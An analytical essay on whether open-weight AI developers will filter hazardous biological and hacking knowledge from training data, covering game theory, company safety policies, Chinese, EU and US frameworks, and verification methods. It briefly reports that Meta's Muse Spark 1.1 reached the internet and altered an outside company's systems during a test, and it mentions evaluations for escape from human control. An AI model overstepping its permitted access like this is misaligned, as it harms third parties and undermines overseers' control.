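This is a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful participant determines how well everyone is protected. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described it in 1983, using an imaginary island where each resident builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so a resident who builds higher than that wastes money.

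Filtering works the same way when several developers are about to release equally capable models and attackers can use any of them. Say that filtering costs each developer c, and that each gains a benefit b if all of them filter. If even one does not, attackers use that developer's model and nobody gains anything. With c = 2 and b = 10, a single developer faces these results:

| | Every other developer filters | At least one other does not |
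|---|---|---|
| This developer filters | b − c = 8 | −c = −2 |
| This developer does not filter | 0 | 0 |

If every other developer filters, this one is better off filtering too, because stopping would save 2 and lose 10. If any other developer does not filter, this one is better off not filtering, because it would lose 2 and gain nothing. So the outcome is stable, meaning that no developer can gain by changing its decision alone, only when everyone filters or no one does. If three out of five filter, for example, each of the three can save 2 by stopping. All of the developers would prefer the outcome in which everyone filters.

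In practice, a developer has to guess what the others will do. If it puts the probability that they will all filter at p, its expected net benefit from filtering is pb − c, which is positive only if p is greater than c/b, or 20% in this example. Suppose it is certain that three rivals will filter but gives the fourth only a 15% chance of doing so. The expected benefit is then 1.5 and the cost is 2, so it doesn't filter. The three reliable rivals can make the same calculation, so doubt about one company can stop four willing developers from filtering.

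Even unjustified doubt can keep developers waiting. A developer that privately trusts the fourth company may still hold back because it expects the others not to trust it. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) note that in weakest-link games, expecting someone else to contribute the minimum is enough to justify doing the same. They cite overwhelming evidence that groups in experiments, with rare exceptions, fail to reach the outcome that is best for everyone. AI companies have some advantages over players in an experiment, because they can negotiate and test each other's released models, but they also have far more money to lose if their trust is misplaced.

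Most of the benefit of preventing an attack goes to people outside the company, and b includes only the part that the developer cares about. If b is smaller than c, a case the table leaves out, the developer will not filter even when it is certain that everyone else will, and better information about rivals won't change that.

The weakest-link description also fails when one developer is far ahead. Nobody else can then supply the knowledge the leader filters out, so the leader's filtering works even if no one else filters, until someone catches up.

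### When each participant adds something

Some protections grow with each participant. In the simplest version, each developer that filters loses 2 units and provides a benefit of 1 unit to every developer, including itself. If five developers all filter, each receives 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. If one stops filtering while the other four continue, it receives 4 and loses nothing. Each developer does better by not filtering, whatever the others do, but all of them are worse off if nobody filters than if everyone does.

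Economists call this a public-good game. A developer that fully trusts its rivals to filter has the most to gain from leaving the filtering to them, so trust does not solve the problem. The incentives have to change, for example through regulation or customers who insist on filtered models. In a weakest-link game, by contrast, convincing evidence that the others are filtering may be enough to get developers to filter too, if they care enough about the result.

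Biology is closer to the weakest-link case, because a single capable group could do enormous damage. If four of five equally good models lack the relevant knowledge, such a group will use the fifth.

Ordinary cybercrime is closer to the public-good case. Some of its many offenders stick with a familiar model, so each developer that filters hinders a few more of them. But state hacking agencies can search for the best model, run it on their own hardware and train it further, so one unfiltered model is enough for them.

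Delay falls somewhere between the two. In the earlier example, five developers each release an adequate model at a rate of 0.5 a year. If k of them filter, the expected wait for an unfiltered model is 1/((5 − k) × 0.5) years:

| Developers that filter | Expected wait | Added by the last one to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 years | |
| 1 | 0.5 years | about 5 weeks |
| 2 | 8 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 1 year | 4 months |
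| 4 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 5 | no unfiltered release | permanent protection |

Even the first developer to filter adds some delay, so the group is less likely to get stuck with no one filtering than in a pure weakest-link game. But the fourth adds ten times as much delay as the first, so each developer still has a reason to wait for others to start.

Short delays probably help more in cybersecurity than in biosecurity. A software company can fix a serious flaw in weeks, but defences against a new disease, such as vaccines and better monitoring, take much longer to build.

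### What filtering costs a developer

Running the filter takes little computing power. Staff time costs more, because specialists have to decide what counts as hazardous and check what the classifier removes.

The model may also lose dual-use abilities. Jerry Wei of Anthropic expected this from any biology filter strong enough to work well. A hacking filter would affect companies that test their own software.

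Some users may move from a filtered model to an unfiltered rival. The Next Web reports that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Although refusals differ from filtering, a customer with a legitimate security job would respond to both in much the same way, by using the model that can do the job.

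Kimi K3.1 Pro is the obvious place to look for such an effect, but the early evidence for one is weak. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, said in an October podcast that users' response to the model was mixed despite its excellent benchmark scores (*Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*; Lambert, 2026). It was about 20 points behind GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific computing. Lambert's tentative explanation was that Moonshot had slightly overdone the reinforcement learning, so the response gives little reason to think that users missed the hacking material.

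If users do leave, the cost of filtering depends on what rivals do. When everyone filters, customers have no unfiltered model to move to. When someone does not, a developer that filters pays c and also loses business worth m. Filtering is then worthwhile only if

p > (c + m)/(b + m)

With c = 2, b = 10 and m = 6, the developer needs to be more than 50% confident that everyone else will filter, instead of 20%. Small doubts about each of many rivals can keep its confidence below that level. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of filtering, the chance that all of them do is 66% with four rivals but only 39% with nine.

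Filtering can also benefit a company in ways that do not depend on its rivals. Williams and colleagues suggest that high safety standards can attract customers, partners and staff, protect a company's reputation after an incident, and prepare it for future regulation. If these gains exceed the cost of filtering, the company should filter regardless of what its rivals do. But Williams and colleagues discuss safety measures in general and don't estimate the gains, so it is hard to tell how often the gains from filtering would exceed its cost.

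Timing makes waiting harder than the payoff table implies. A company can switch on or off the outer safeguards on a closed model within days of a rival's release. But it has to choose a pretraining filter before training begins, when it may not know what its rivals will publish months later. A developer that waits to see whether rivals' models contain hazardous knowledge may by then have trained its own model on the same material.

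### The dispute over defenders

Filtering hacking knowledge could also hurt defenders, and some security specialists think this harm outweighs the benefit of keeping the knowledge from attackers. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, makes the broader case for capable models in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026). Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it.

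Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods, so AI helps it less. Defenders are losing now, so they have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly. Saxe wants them to use AI on ordinary weaknesses as well, such as outdated software and administrator pages open to anyone on the internet.

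The argument can be made even if open models are dangerous. In another article, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe accepts that attackers can use these models to find unknown flaws without anyone watching and to run long frauds with little human supervision. But Saxe considers it futile to try to stop the technology from spreading, because the United States and China would have to cooperate more closely than they have on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. That objection is strongest against a complete ban on dangerous abilities in open models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, filtered some hacking material without any agreement between the two countries.

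Saxe also wants stronger American open-weight models because Chinese models could end up running commands on servers throughout the world's democracies. Saxe thinks this danger far outweighs the help that stronger open models would give attackers. The danger is a good reason for American companies to publish competitive models, but a much weaker reason not to filter them. Most work on a server doesn't require writing exploits, so a good filtered model could still compete for it.

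Others have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same spread of capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It warned at the time that such abilities would soon reach people who were not committed to using them safely, and that the consequences could be severe. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now names safety as its main worry about open weights, having earlier focused on the theft of intellectual property. The company competes with open-weight developers, which is a reason to check its warnings against other evidence.

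The nonprofit SaferAI is also worried, and its Henry Papadatos told reporters that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, disagrees. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and he argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls that overstated. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng in The Batch, treats the incident as a clear example of open models making defence easier. The incident does show that open models can help in an emergency, but one case can't show whether they help defenders more than attackers overall.

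Lambert's change of tone during 2026 is a useful guide to how the evidence has changed. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* called the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models match closed ones a good balance between safety and openness. The measured lag in hacking turned out to be shorter, at four to seven months. Later, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released with open weights that spring. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of serious harm.

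A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, including some in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab. People in the field called it "Black October". On 30 October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) largely stood by the earlier judgment, but Lambert admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole industry has to change how it maintains software, but still saw a large difference between that and the failure of public infrastructure. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for instance, was only one step in an attack, since a criminal would also have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

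Black October is ambiguous evidence. Disclosing a flaw lets others fix it, so a surge in disclosures may partly reflect successful defence. But the surge also gives attackers a long list of targets until everyone installs the fixes. The number of disclosures doesn't show whether open models caused more harm than they prevented, and neither side has published a good estimate of that.

Landolt and colleagues argue more precisely that giving everyone the same AI model may not help defenders. In their mathematical model, a defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the published fix. Improving both sides equally doesn't make up for the defender's extra steps and can leave the defender worse off, but giving defenders the new model first helps. The researchers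 note that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

Their result depends on simplifications that matter here. The model has one attacker and one defender, each taking one action per round, so it leaves out Saxe's point that defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power. The estimates of what AI adds at each step come from panels of language models used in place of experts. The general point is still sound. Defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers, and publishing weights to everybody at once does not put them ahead.

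In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI appeals to the same idea when it describes a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. For some abilities, that window had already closed. In June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had agreed with a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that it was no longer possible to restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users.

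### Defenders can switch models too

The option to switch models weakens the arguments on both sides of this dispute. If attackers can replace a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so can defenders. On Moonshot's exploit test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored only 4.8 points below the unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro. A security team that needs a model to write test exploits can switch to DeepSeek's model and lose no more than an attacker would.

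It is inconsistent to argue that filtering is pointless because everyone can download another model and also that it deprives defenders of something essential, since defenders can download that other model too. But if filtering works because attackers stay with a familiar model, some defenders will also stay with it and lose the benefit of the missing knowledge.

Defenders and attackers may still differ in how easily they switch models. A hospital may have rules against software from certain countries, or need months to approve a new model, while a criminal has no such rules. In Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, in which case filtering could harm defenders more than attackers.

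But defenders, unlike most attackers, can prove who they are and apply for access to a closed model with fewer restrictions, as the organisations in Project Glasswing did. A developer could also publish a filtered model and let vetted security teams use an unfiltered version on its own servers. If no unfiltered substitute is available for download, this would give defenders the head start that Landolt and colleagues recommend. Vaccine researchers who need the virology that a filter removes could get access in the same way. This would work less well for small organisations and for researchers in countries where companies rarely offer such access, and both groups are among those who benefit most from open weights.

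### How marginal-risk reasoning can ratchet

Small increases in marginal risk can add up, and because nobody can recall published weights, the baseline for the next developer's comparison never falls. Williams and colleagues call this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" effect. They also warn of a faster race to the bottom, in which one company abandons a precaution and its competitors do the same.

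The ExploitBench scores of GLM-5.2 (24%), Kimi K3 (32%) and GLM-5.3 (54.4%) show how the gradual version could work. A rule that allowed any release adding fewer than ten points to the best open-weight score would have permitted Kimi K3 and blocked GLM-5.3, which was 22 points ahead. But if other developers had first published models that scored 39% and 47%, GLM-5.3 would have added only seven points and passed with the same score.

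Mistakes about rivals have the same effect. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that some dangerous ability is already available, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. Once that developer publishes its weights, the ability becomes available, and the other nine can correctly say that they would add nothing by releasing it too.

Thinking Machines reasoned carefully in this way when it decided to release Inkling. Because the model was not at the frontier, the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Its staff tested Inkling and a smaller version for knowledge of weapons and hacking and for the ability to use that knowledge in realistic settings. Four outside organisations tested Inkling for other kinds of harm as well, including its treatment of vulnerable users and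 attempts to escape human control. Versions the company had trained to comply with harmful requests also remained comparable to models already available.

Thinking Machines concluded that neither version of Inkling was likely to add material risk, partly because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous subjects, and defenders already had to deal with them. The company did not treat this as sufficient on its own, and also considered whether Inkling's image and audio capabilities, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

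The conclusion is reasonable on the evidence Thinking Machines gives. Inkling also scored below GLM-5.2 on autonomous work, so its release is unlikely to have raised the highest level of capability available to attackers. But the release gave the next developer one more model to cite when arguing that its own release would add nothing. It also made existing capabilities slightly harder to withdraw, because removing any one model from hosting sites achieves less when attackers can use another.

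The same reasoning leads to inaction when applied to filtering. A developer whose model is slightly behind the open-weight frontier can always show that removing hazardous knowledge would change little, and one slightly ahead can say that the difference is small. Thinking Machines expects its assessment to change as its models approach the frontier, and has promised a fuller framework that includes the conditions under which it would stop. Without such conditions, outsiders can't easily tell when the comparison would require a developer to hold something back.

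Ignoring substitutes altogether would be worse in many cases. If regulators had set a fixed limit that GLM-5.2 already exceeded, they could have blocked a later, weaker model while GLM-5.2 stayed online. This would not have hindered attackers, but researchers and small companies would have lost a model they could inspect and adapt. Established developers would also have gained an advantage, because their earlier releases would have remained in use while newcomers could not publish equivalents.

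A developer can avoid both problems by comparing its model with current substitutes and with the tools of a fixed year. For part of its assessment of biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, measures whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Rival models released after 2021 can't make a model look safer on that measure.

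### Rules that relax when others are less careful

Several companies' safety policies include a comparison with rivals. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found thirteen organisations with safety policies, at least six of which referred to competitors' models directly or by implication. Most of these provisions concern safeguards in general or protection against theft, not filtering in particular.

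OpenAI's policy on responding to other developers' releases is among the most explicit. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 contains no such provision, but OpenAI wrote it mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union and still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

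Requiring a company to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's is a weak limit if the rival has almost none, because the company could greatly weaken its own and still comply. Protection therefore depends mainly on the judgment about overall risk.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. In May 2025 it let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, the company would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The unconditional part includes strong protections, such as classifiers, for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Some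 measures that Anthropic had promised to take alone became recommendations. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

This division makes the weakest-link problem explicit. A company can commit to the measures that are worthwhile even if it acts alone, and wait for others before adopting the rest. Companies could then postpone filtering indefinitely, because its benefits depend so heavily on what their rivals do.

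Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 makes a similar point about measures that work only if the whole industry adopts them. This version drops an earlier statement that the company's own adoption might depend on what others did, but it still allows weaker protection against theft for a model that is not meaningfully different from less secure public ones. Microsoft's policy measures what a new model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's policy makes the comparison with publicly available research and tools, which might include other models.

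In principle, Meta's policy of February 2025 goes furthest in making a model's risk rating depend on other models. Under this policy, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies each develop an equally dangerous model, neither meets this definition, because the scenario could occur with either one. Both could then be published, even though withholding both would remove the danger. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

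The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, contains a narrower exemption. Signatories promise to protect their most powerful models against theft and unauthorised release. The text in *AI Act Documents* exempts a model from this commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, so an equally capable model does not qualify. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

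The exemption does not cover the code's separate commitment on safety measures, where filtering would more naturally belong. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether a company may use competitors' models to justify weaker measures under that commitment.

Courts may be stricter than company policies. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some places would hold all of them liable. If judges treated AI developers the same way, a developer could be held liable for not filtering even when an unfiltered substitute was available. That risk would offset some of the disadvantage of filtering alone and make waiting less attractive. No court seems to have decided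 such a case about hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model.

A promise to follow one's rivals can also help a group if it binds everyone. Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that players can escape the weakest-link problem if each commits in advance to match the lowest contribution among the others. Nobody then risks contributing alone, and anyone who contributes less lowers everyone else's contribution to the same level. OpenAI's provision is somewhat similar, since it starts from strong safeguards and allows weaker ones after a rival's release. But it is one company's policy, which that company can rewrite, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. For filtering, developers would have to make such commitments before training, because a company cannot match its rivals' filters once its own model has learned the material.

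## Proposals for filtering across the industry

A developer has to choose its pretraining filter before it knows what its rivals will publish. Developers that want to rely on one another need to agree in advance on what to remove, but no such agreement seems to exist. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no common standard even for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Governments, companies and research groups have proposed parts of a standard, and several of these proposals mention filtering.

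### What a norm would have to settle

If developers agreed only to "filter hazardous knowledge", each could decide for itself what that meant. A usable norm would have to specify the subjects it covers and set a threshold for removal. Someone would also have to maintain the list of hazardous material, and outsiders would need a way to check compliance.

Biology is probably the easiest subject to agree on, because filtering seems to work best on whole scientific fields. Specialists disagree about whether filtering hacking knowledge does more good than harm. An industry norm could cover only biological and chemical weapons at first, but it would then do nothing about hacking, where the evidence that downloadable models are dangerous is strongest.

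The norm would also have to cover the data used at every stage of training, including any text that other models generated. Otherwise a developer could remove hazardous material at one stage and bring it back at another.

The threshold is hard to set. Suppose a collection contains a million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones would remove 950 hazardous documents and almost 20,000 harmless ones, leaving 50 hazardous documents in the data. If another developer ran the same filter on a similar collection a hundred times as large, 5,000 would remain. Both developers would satisfy a rule to catch 95%, but the second developer's model would have far more hazardous text to learn from. An English word list would also miss the same material in Chinese, and Casper and colleagues list filtering across many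 languages as an unsolved problem.

A rule about the finished model would avoid some of these problems. It could cap the model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge, measured with its refusals removed and after a stated amount of adversarial fine-tuning. Developers could then use whatever method worked. Tse and colleagues mention one that puts selected abilities into separate modules during pretraining, so the developer can leave them out of the release, though researchers have shown this only at small scale. However, a developer would learn whether its model passed only after paying for the training run.

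### What the proposals ask of developers

The most detailed proposal for open-weight models is the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026. In it, Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences. They base this on studies from 2025, including *Deep Ignorance*, and do not discuss the later retest by Rosati and colleagues. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet know which texts produce which abilities, so they recommend filtering without specifying what to remove.

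Tse and colleagues ask developers to estimate, before training, how much more dangerous a model would be with its safeguards removed. They cite evidence that this difference grows as models get larger, so the estimate should influence both the size of the model and the investment in safety.

How much testing a release needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release. A model that equals them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance. A model well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance.

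This scale has the same weakness as Moonshot's release policy, because a release well below the closed frontier can still greatly improve what attackers can obtain. The framework partly corrects for this by also sorting releases into green, yellow and red zones. A model is green only if its risk would remain acceptable even after someone maliciously retrained it. The developer restricts or stages the release of a yellow model and suspends the release of a red one. The red lines describe unacceptable outcomes, so they do not change when a rival publishes a stronger model.

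Z.ai's participation gives the framework some weight, since the company publishes some of the strongest open-weight models. But the framework doesn't commit Z.ai to filtering its next model.

In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute named data curation and full-access audits as two of the most important protections for open-weight models. It presented its ratings as the best guesses of its technical staff. In a full-access audit, testers have the model's weights and can retrain it, rather than only asking it questions. The institute also published a checklist for developers to describe how they managed the risks of a release. The institute had helped run the *Deep Ignorance* study, so its support for filtering is not independent confirmation of that study's results.

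The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the American companies Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists ways to prevent biological misuse in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). It describes the list as an overview, not a set of instructions. Some of its members' safety policies mention filtering, while all of them include refusal training and automated monitoring of prompts and answers. Anyone with a model's weights can remove those last two protections.

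TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, asks developers in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) to select training data strictly so that it excludes sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body.

The committee has revised the framework twice since then. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. Xinhua's report on the September launch, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), notes that the committee adjusted the technical measures, so the 2024 wording may no longer be current. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee also wants open-source developers and communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify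 prohibited uses, none of which removes knowledge from a model.

A separate Chinese standard deals directly with training data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 implements data security specifications for generative artificial intelligence pre-training standard*, it calls on developers to filter out samples they have identified as risky. Developers should do the same with AI-generated text before using it for fine-tuning, which could help stop hazardous knowledge from passing between models.

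The standard is hard to assess from abroad. Georgetown University's CSET translated a draft of *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, by China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards agency (SAC), but had not found a public copy of the final version when it published the translation. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who thinks Chinese AI rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. But if Chinese developers already screen training text for those purposes, adding a category for weapons knowledge should take them less work than building a filter from scratch.

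None of these documents legally requires a developer to filter hazardous knowledge. The Chinese data standard comes closest, but it is recommended, not mandatory. China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI services mainly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights, according to Özcan and colleagues. The EU's AI Act is also binding, but its code of practice is voluntary.

### The American review

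The United States has a voluntary programme for reviewing advanced models, but it apparently leaves out open-weight ones. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that the White House framework covered certain closed models and examined them for cyber risk. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones, and the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against such restrictions. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the exclusion of open models from the safety review partly to this campaign.

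MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, considers the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate could face export controls or another intervention. Few details are public, so it is unclear whether reviewers consider training data.

Meta's plans show how odd the exclusion is. During a cybersecurity test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered an outside company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version. If the exclusion applied, the government would have less opportunity to examine that version than Muse Spark 1.1, even though Meta could switch off the closed model but could never recall the published weights.

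MacCarthy wants Congress to make reviews mandatory for both open and closed models and to ban models that fail. The government could enforce a ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and through the cloud companies that run large models. Critics object that copies spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would mainly stop law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that driving a model underground would still make it much less attractive. That answer is reasonable for ordinary criminals, who tend to use convenient models, but not for a well-organised group planning a biological attack. American law is also hard to enforce against Chinese hosting sites such as ModelScope, and MacCarthy accepts that bans would need international cooperation, particularly with China.

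A review just before release would also come late for filtering, because the developer could not filter the pretraining data without training the model again. If the government found too much hazardous knowledge in the finished model, it could ask the developer to withhold the weights. The review would encourage filtering mainly if developers knew the standard before training and expected to fail the review without filtering.

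### Restricting the data at its source

Another approach is to keep the most hazardous data from reaching developers. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data at a meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes a system for such controls, with pathogen data sorted into five Biosecurity Data Levels and access restricted more tightly at each level. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the proposal would leave most biological data open and protect only the small portion that materially increases the potential for misuse, much as hospitals protect sensitive health records.

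Source controls would not depend on every AI developer's goodwill, because careless developers would have no easier access to hazardous data than careful ones. These controls would also make it harder for attackers to restore filtered knowledge to a model, since finding suitable data is probably a bigger obstacle than paying for computing.

The controls cannot withdraw data that people have already copied, so they would mainly protect the results of future experiments. They suit specialised biological models better than chatbots, which also learn from papers and textbooks. They would also need support in every country that produces such data, and the holdouts could then be laboratories and database operators instead of AI companies.

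Restrictions could also slow legitimate research. In the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise praises the proposal asks how the system would have worked early in the pandemic. An emergency exemption could let health agencies release data quickly, but any AI developer could then train on it.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) suggests controlling specialised biological AI tools as well as the data. Instead of publishing the weights, developers would verify users and set their access according to each tool's risk. This gives up many of the benefits of open release.

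### Who would keep the list

A classification like the Biosecurity Data Levels could also be the basis for a shared filtering list. It would be sensible for a government institute with biosecurity specialists to maintain the list, since companies would hesitate to rely on one controlled by a competitor. Chinese and American developers are unlikely to accept lists from each other's governments, but separate lists would work if they covered much the same material.

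A detailed list of what to filter would itself be hazardous, because it would tell an attacker which papers and techniques matter. An attacker could also use a classifier trained on the list to search the web for the same material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* addresses a similar danger, that reports on biological safety tests may draw attention to ways of misusing AI. It proposes three tiers of reporting so that companies don't share everything with the public.

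The keeper of a filtering list could publish broad categories and give the exact terms, documents and classifier only to vetted developers. There is a precedent in the DNA synthesis industry, where companies screen orders against curated databases of pathogen sequences, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A filtering list could still leak, and each additional developer with access would increase that risk. A leak would matter less if the listed material were already easy to find, but filtering such material is also the least useful.

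### How outsiders could check

Developers usually keep their training data secret. Casper and colleagues found that model documentation often omits even how much data the developer removed and how much computing it used for filtering. Disclosing those two figures would take little effort and reveal few trade secrets, but outsiders could not verify them.

Anyone with enough hardware can test published weights, so they don't have to take a developer's claim of filtering on trust. Such a test is good at exposing a false claim. If a supposedly filtered model, with its refusals removed, answers hard questions about hazardous biology as well as unfiltered models do, the developer either did not filter or filtered badly.

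A low score on the hazardous questions is weaker evidence, since the model may simply be poor at biology. Testers could check by comparing that score with its score on ordinary biology questions. For example, other models that score 80% on ordinary biology might score about 60% on the hazardous questions, while the new model scores 80% and 30%. Its weakness would then be specific to the hazardous material, which is what filtering should produce.

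The developer might also have hidden the knowledge instead of leaving it out. This often happens with unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to forget a subject. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the best unlearning methods. Outsiders can therefore check for hidden knowledge by training the model briefly on an unrelated subject. If hazardous knowledge returns, the model must already have had it, because it could not have learned it from the new text. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, further training on encyclopedia text did not bring the filtered knowledge back.

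Adversarial fine-tuning on hazardous material measures how much training an attacker would need. The result depends on the testers' data and skill, so a failed attempt shows only that one team failed with one set of material. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A norm would therefore have to specify the amount of training and the material, probably a confidential collection that all testers share.

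Small effects are hard to detect. A model that guesses on 400 four-option questions will score between 21% and 29% about 95% of the time, so a score of 28% is consistent with guessing. Anthropic's filter lowered accuracy by only about three points. If the filtered and unfiltered models answered separate sets of questions, each set would need about 2,000 questions for a gap that small to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Outside testers also usually have no unfiltered version to compare with.

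The questions would have to stay secret, or a developer could remove just the documents that answer them. Testers also need to try the model with the tools an attacker would use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that do not show up when testers evaluate either one alone.

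Only an inspection of the training data could show what a developer removed. An auditor could examine the removal records and run the developer's filter on real web pages that specialists had labelled. The auditor would still need some assurance that the developer had trained only on the data it presented. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a Chinese researcher describes a general system of this kind for AI safety, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. But an official quoted in the same report said routine professional testing for contaminated training data was still lacking.

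The most serious limit of testing published weights is that the results come too late to undo the release, though they can damage the developer's reputation and influence its next model. Testers would need access before release, as the UK AI Security Institute recommends, and few outside groups have the hardware to retrain the largest models.

### How few developers would have to agree

A filtering norm would need only a few participants at first. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Thinking Machines would probably cover most of the open-weight models that an attacker would choose for their strength.

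Filtering across the industry would require the cooperation of more companies over time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a given level of capability takes fewer resources to reach as training becomes cheaper. If three companies can produce an ability this year, thirty may be able to in a few years, and any of them could decide not to filter.

If every leading developer filters but one developer behind them refuses, a filtering norm delays attackers' access to each new dangerous ability by as long as that developer lags behind, but does not prevent it permanently. Suppose the holdout is always eight months behind. If the leaders first reach a dangerous level of biological ability in January, attackers get it from the holdout in September.

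Developers of closed models also have a stake in industry-wide filtering. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models give little practical security if highly capable and permissive open-weight alternatives are freely available.

### What American and Chinese developers have in common

The leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese, so a norm limited to American companies would leave out the most important participants. Some groundwork for a wider norm exists. OpenAI and Moonshot have both filtered some hazardous material without an agreement between their governments. TC260's 2024 framework warns that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and American companies' safety policies express much the same concern.

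Experts in China and the United States also discuss how terrorists and criminals might misuse AI. This was one of the main topics when researchers from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution met in Munich in February 2026. The report that followed, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), has a chapter on whether the two countries can contain the danger. According to MacCarthy, the two governments were due to begin official talks on AI safety in September.

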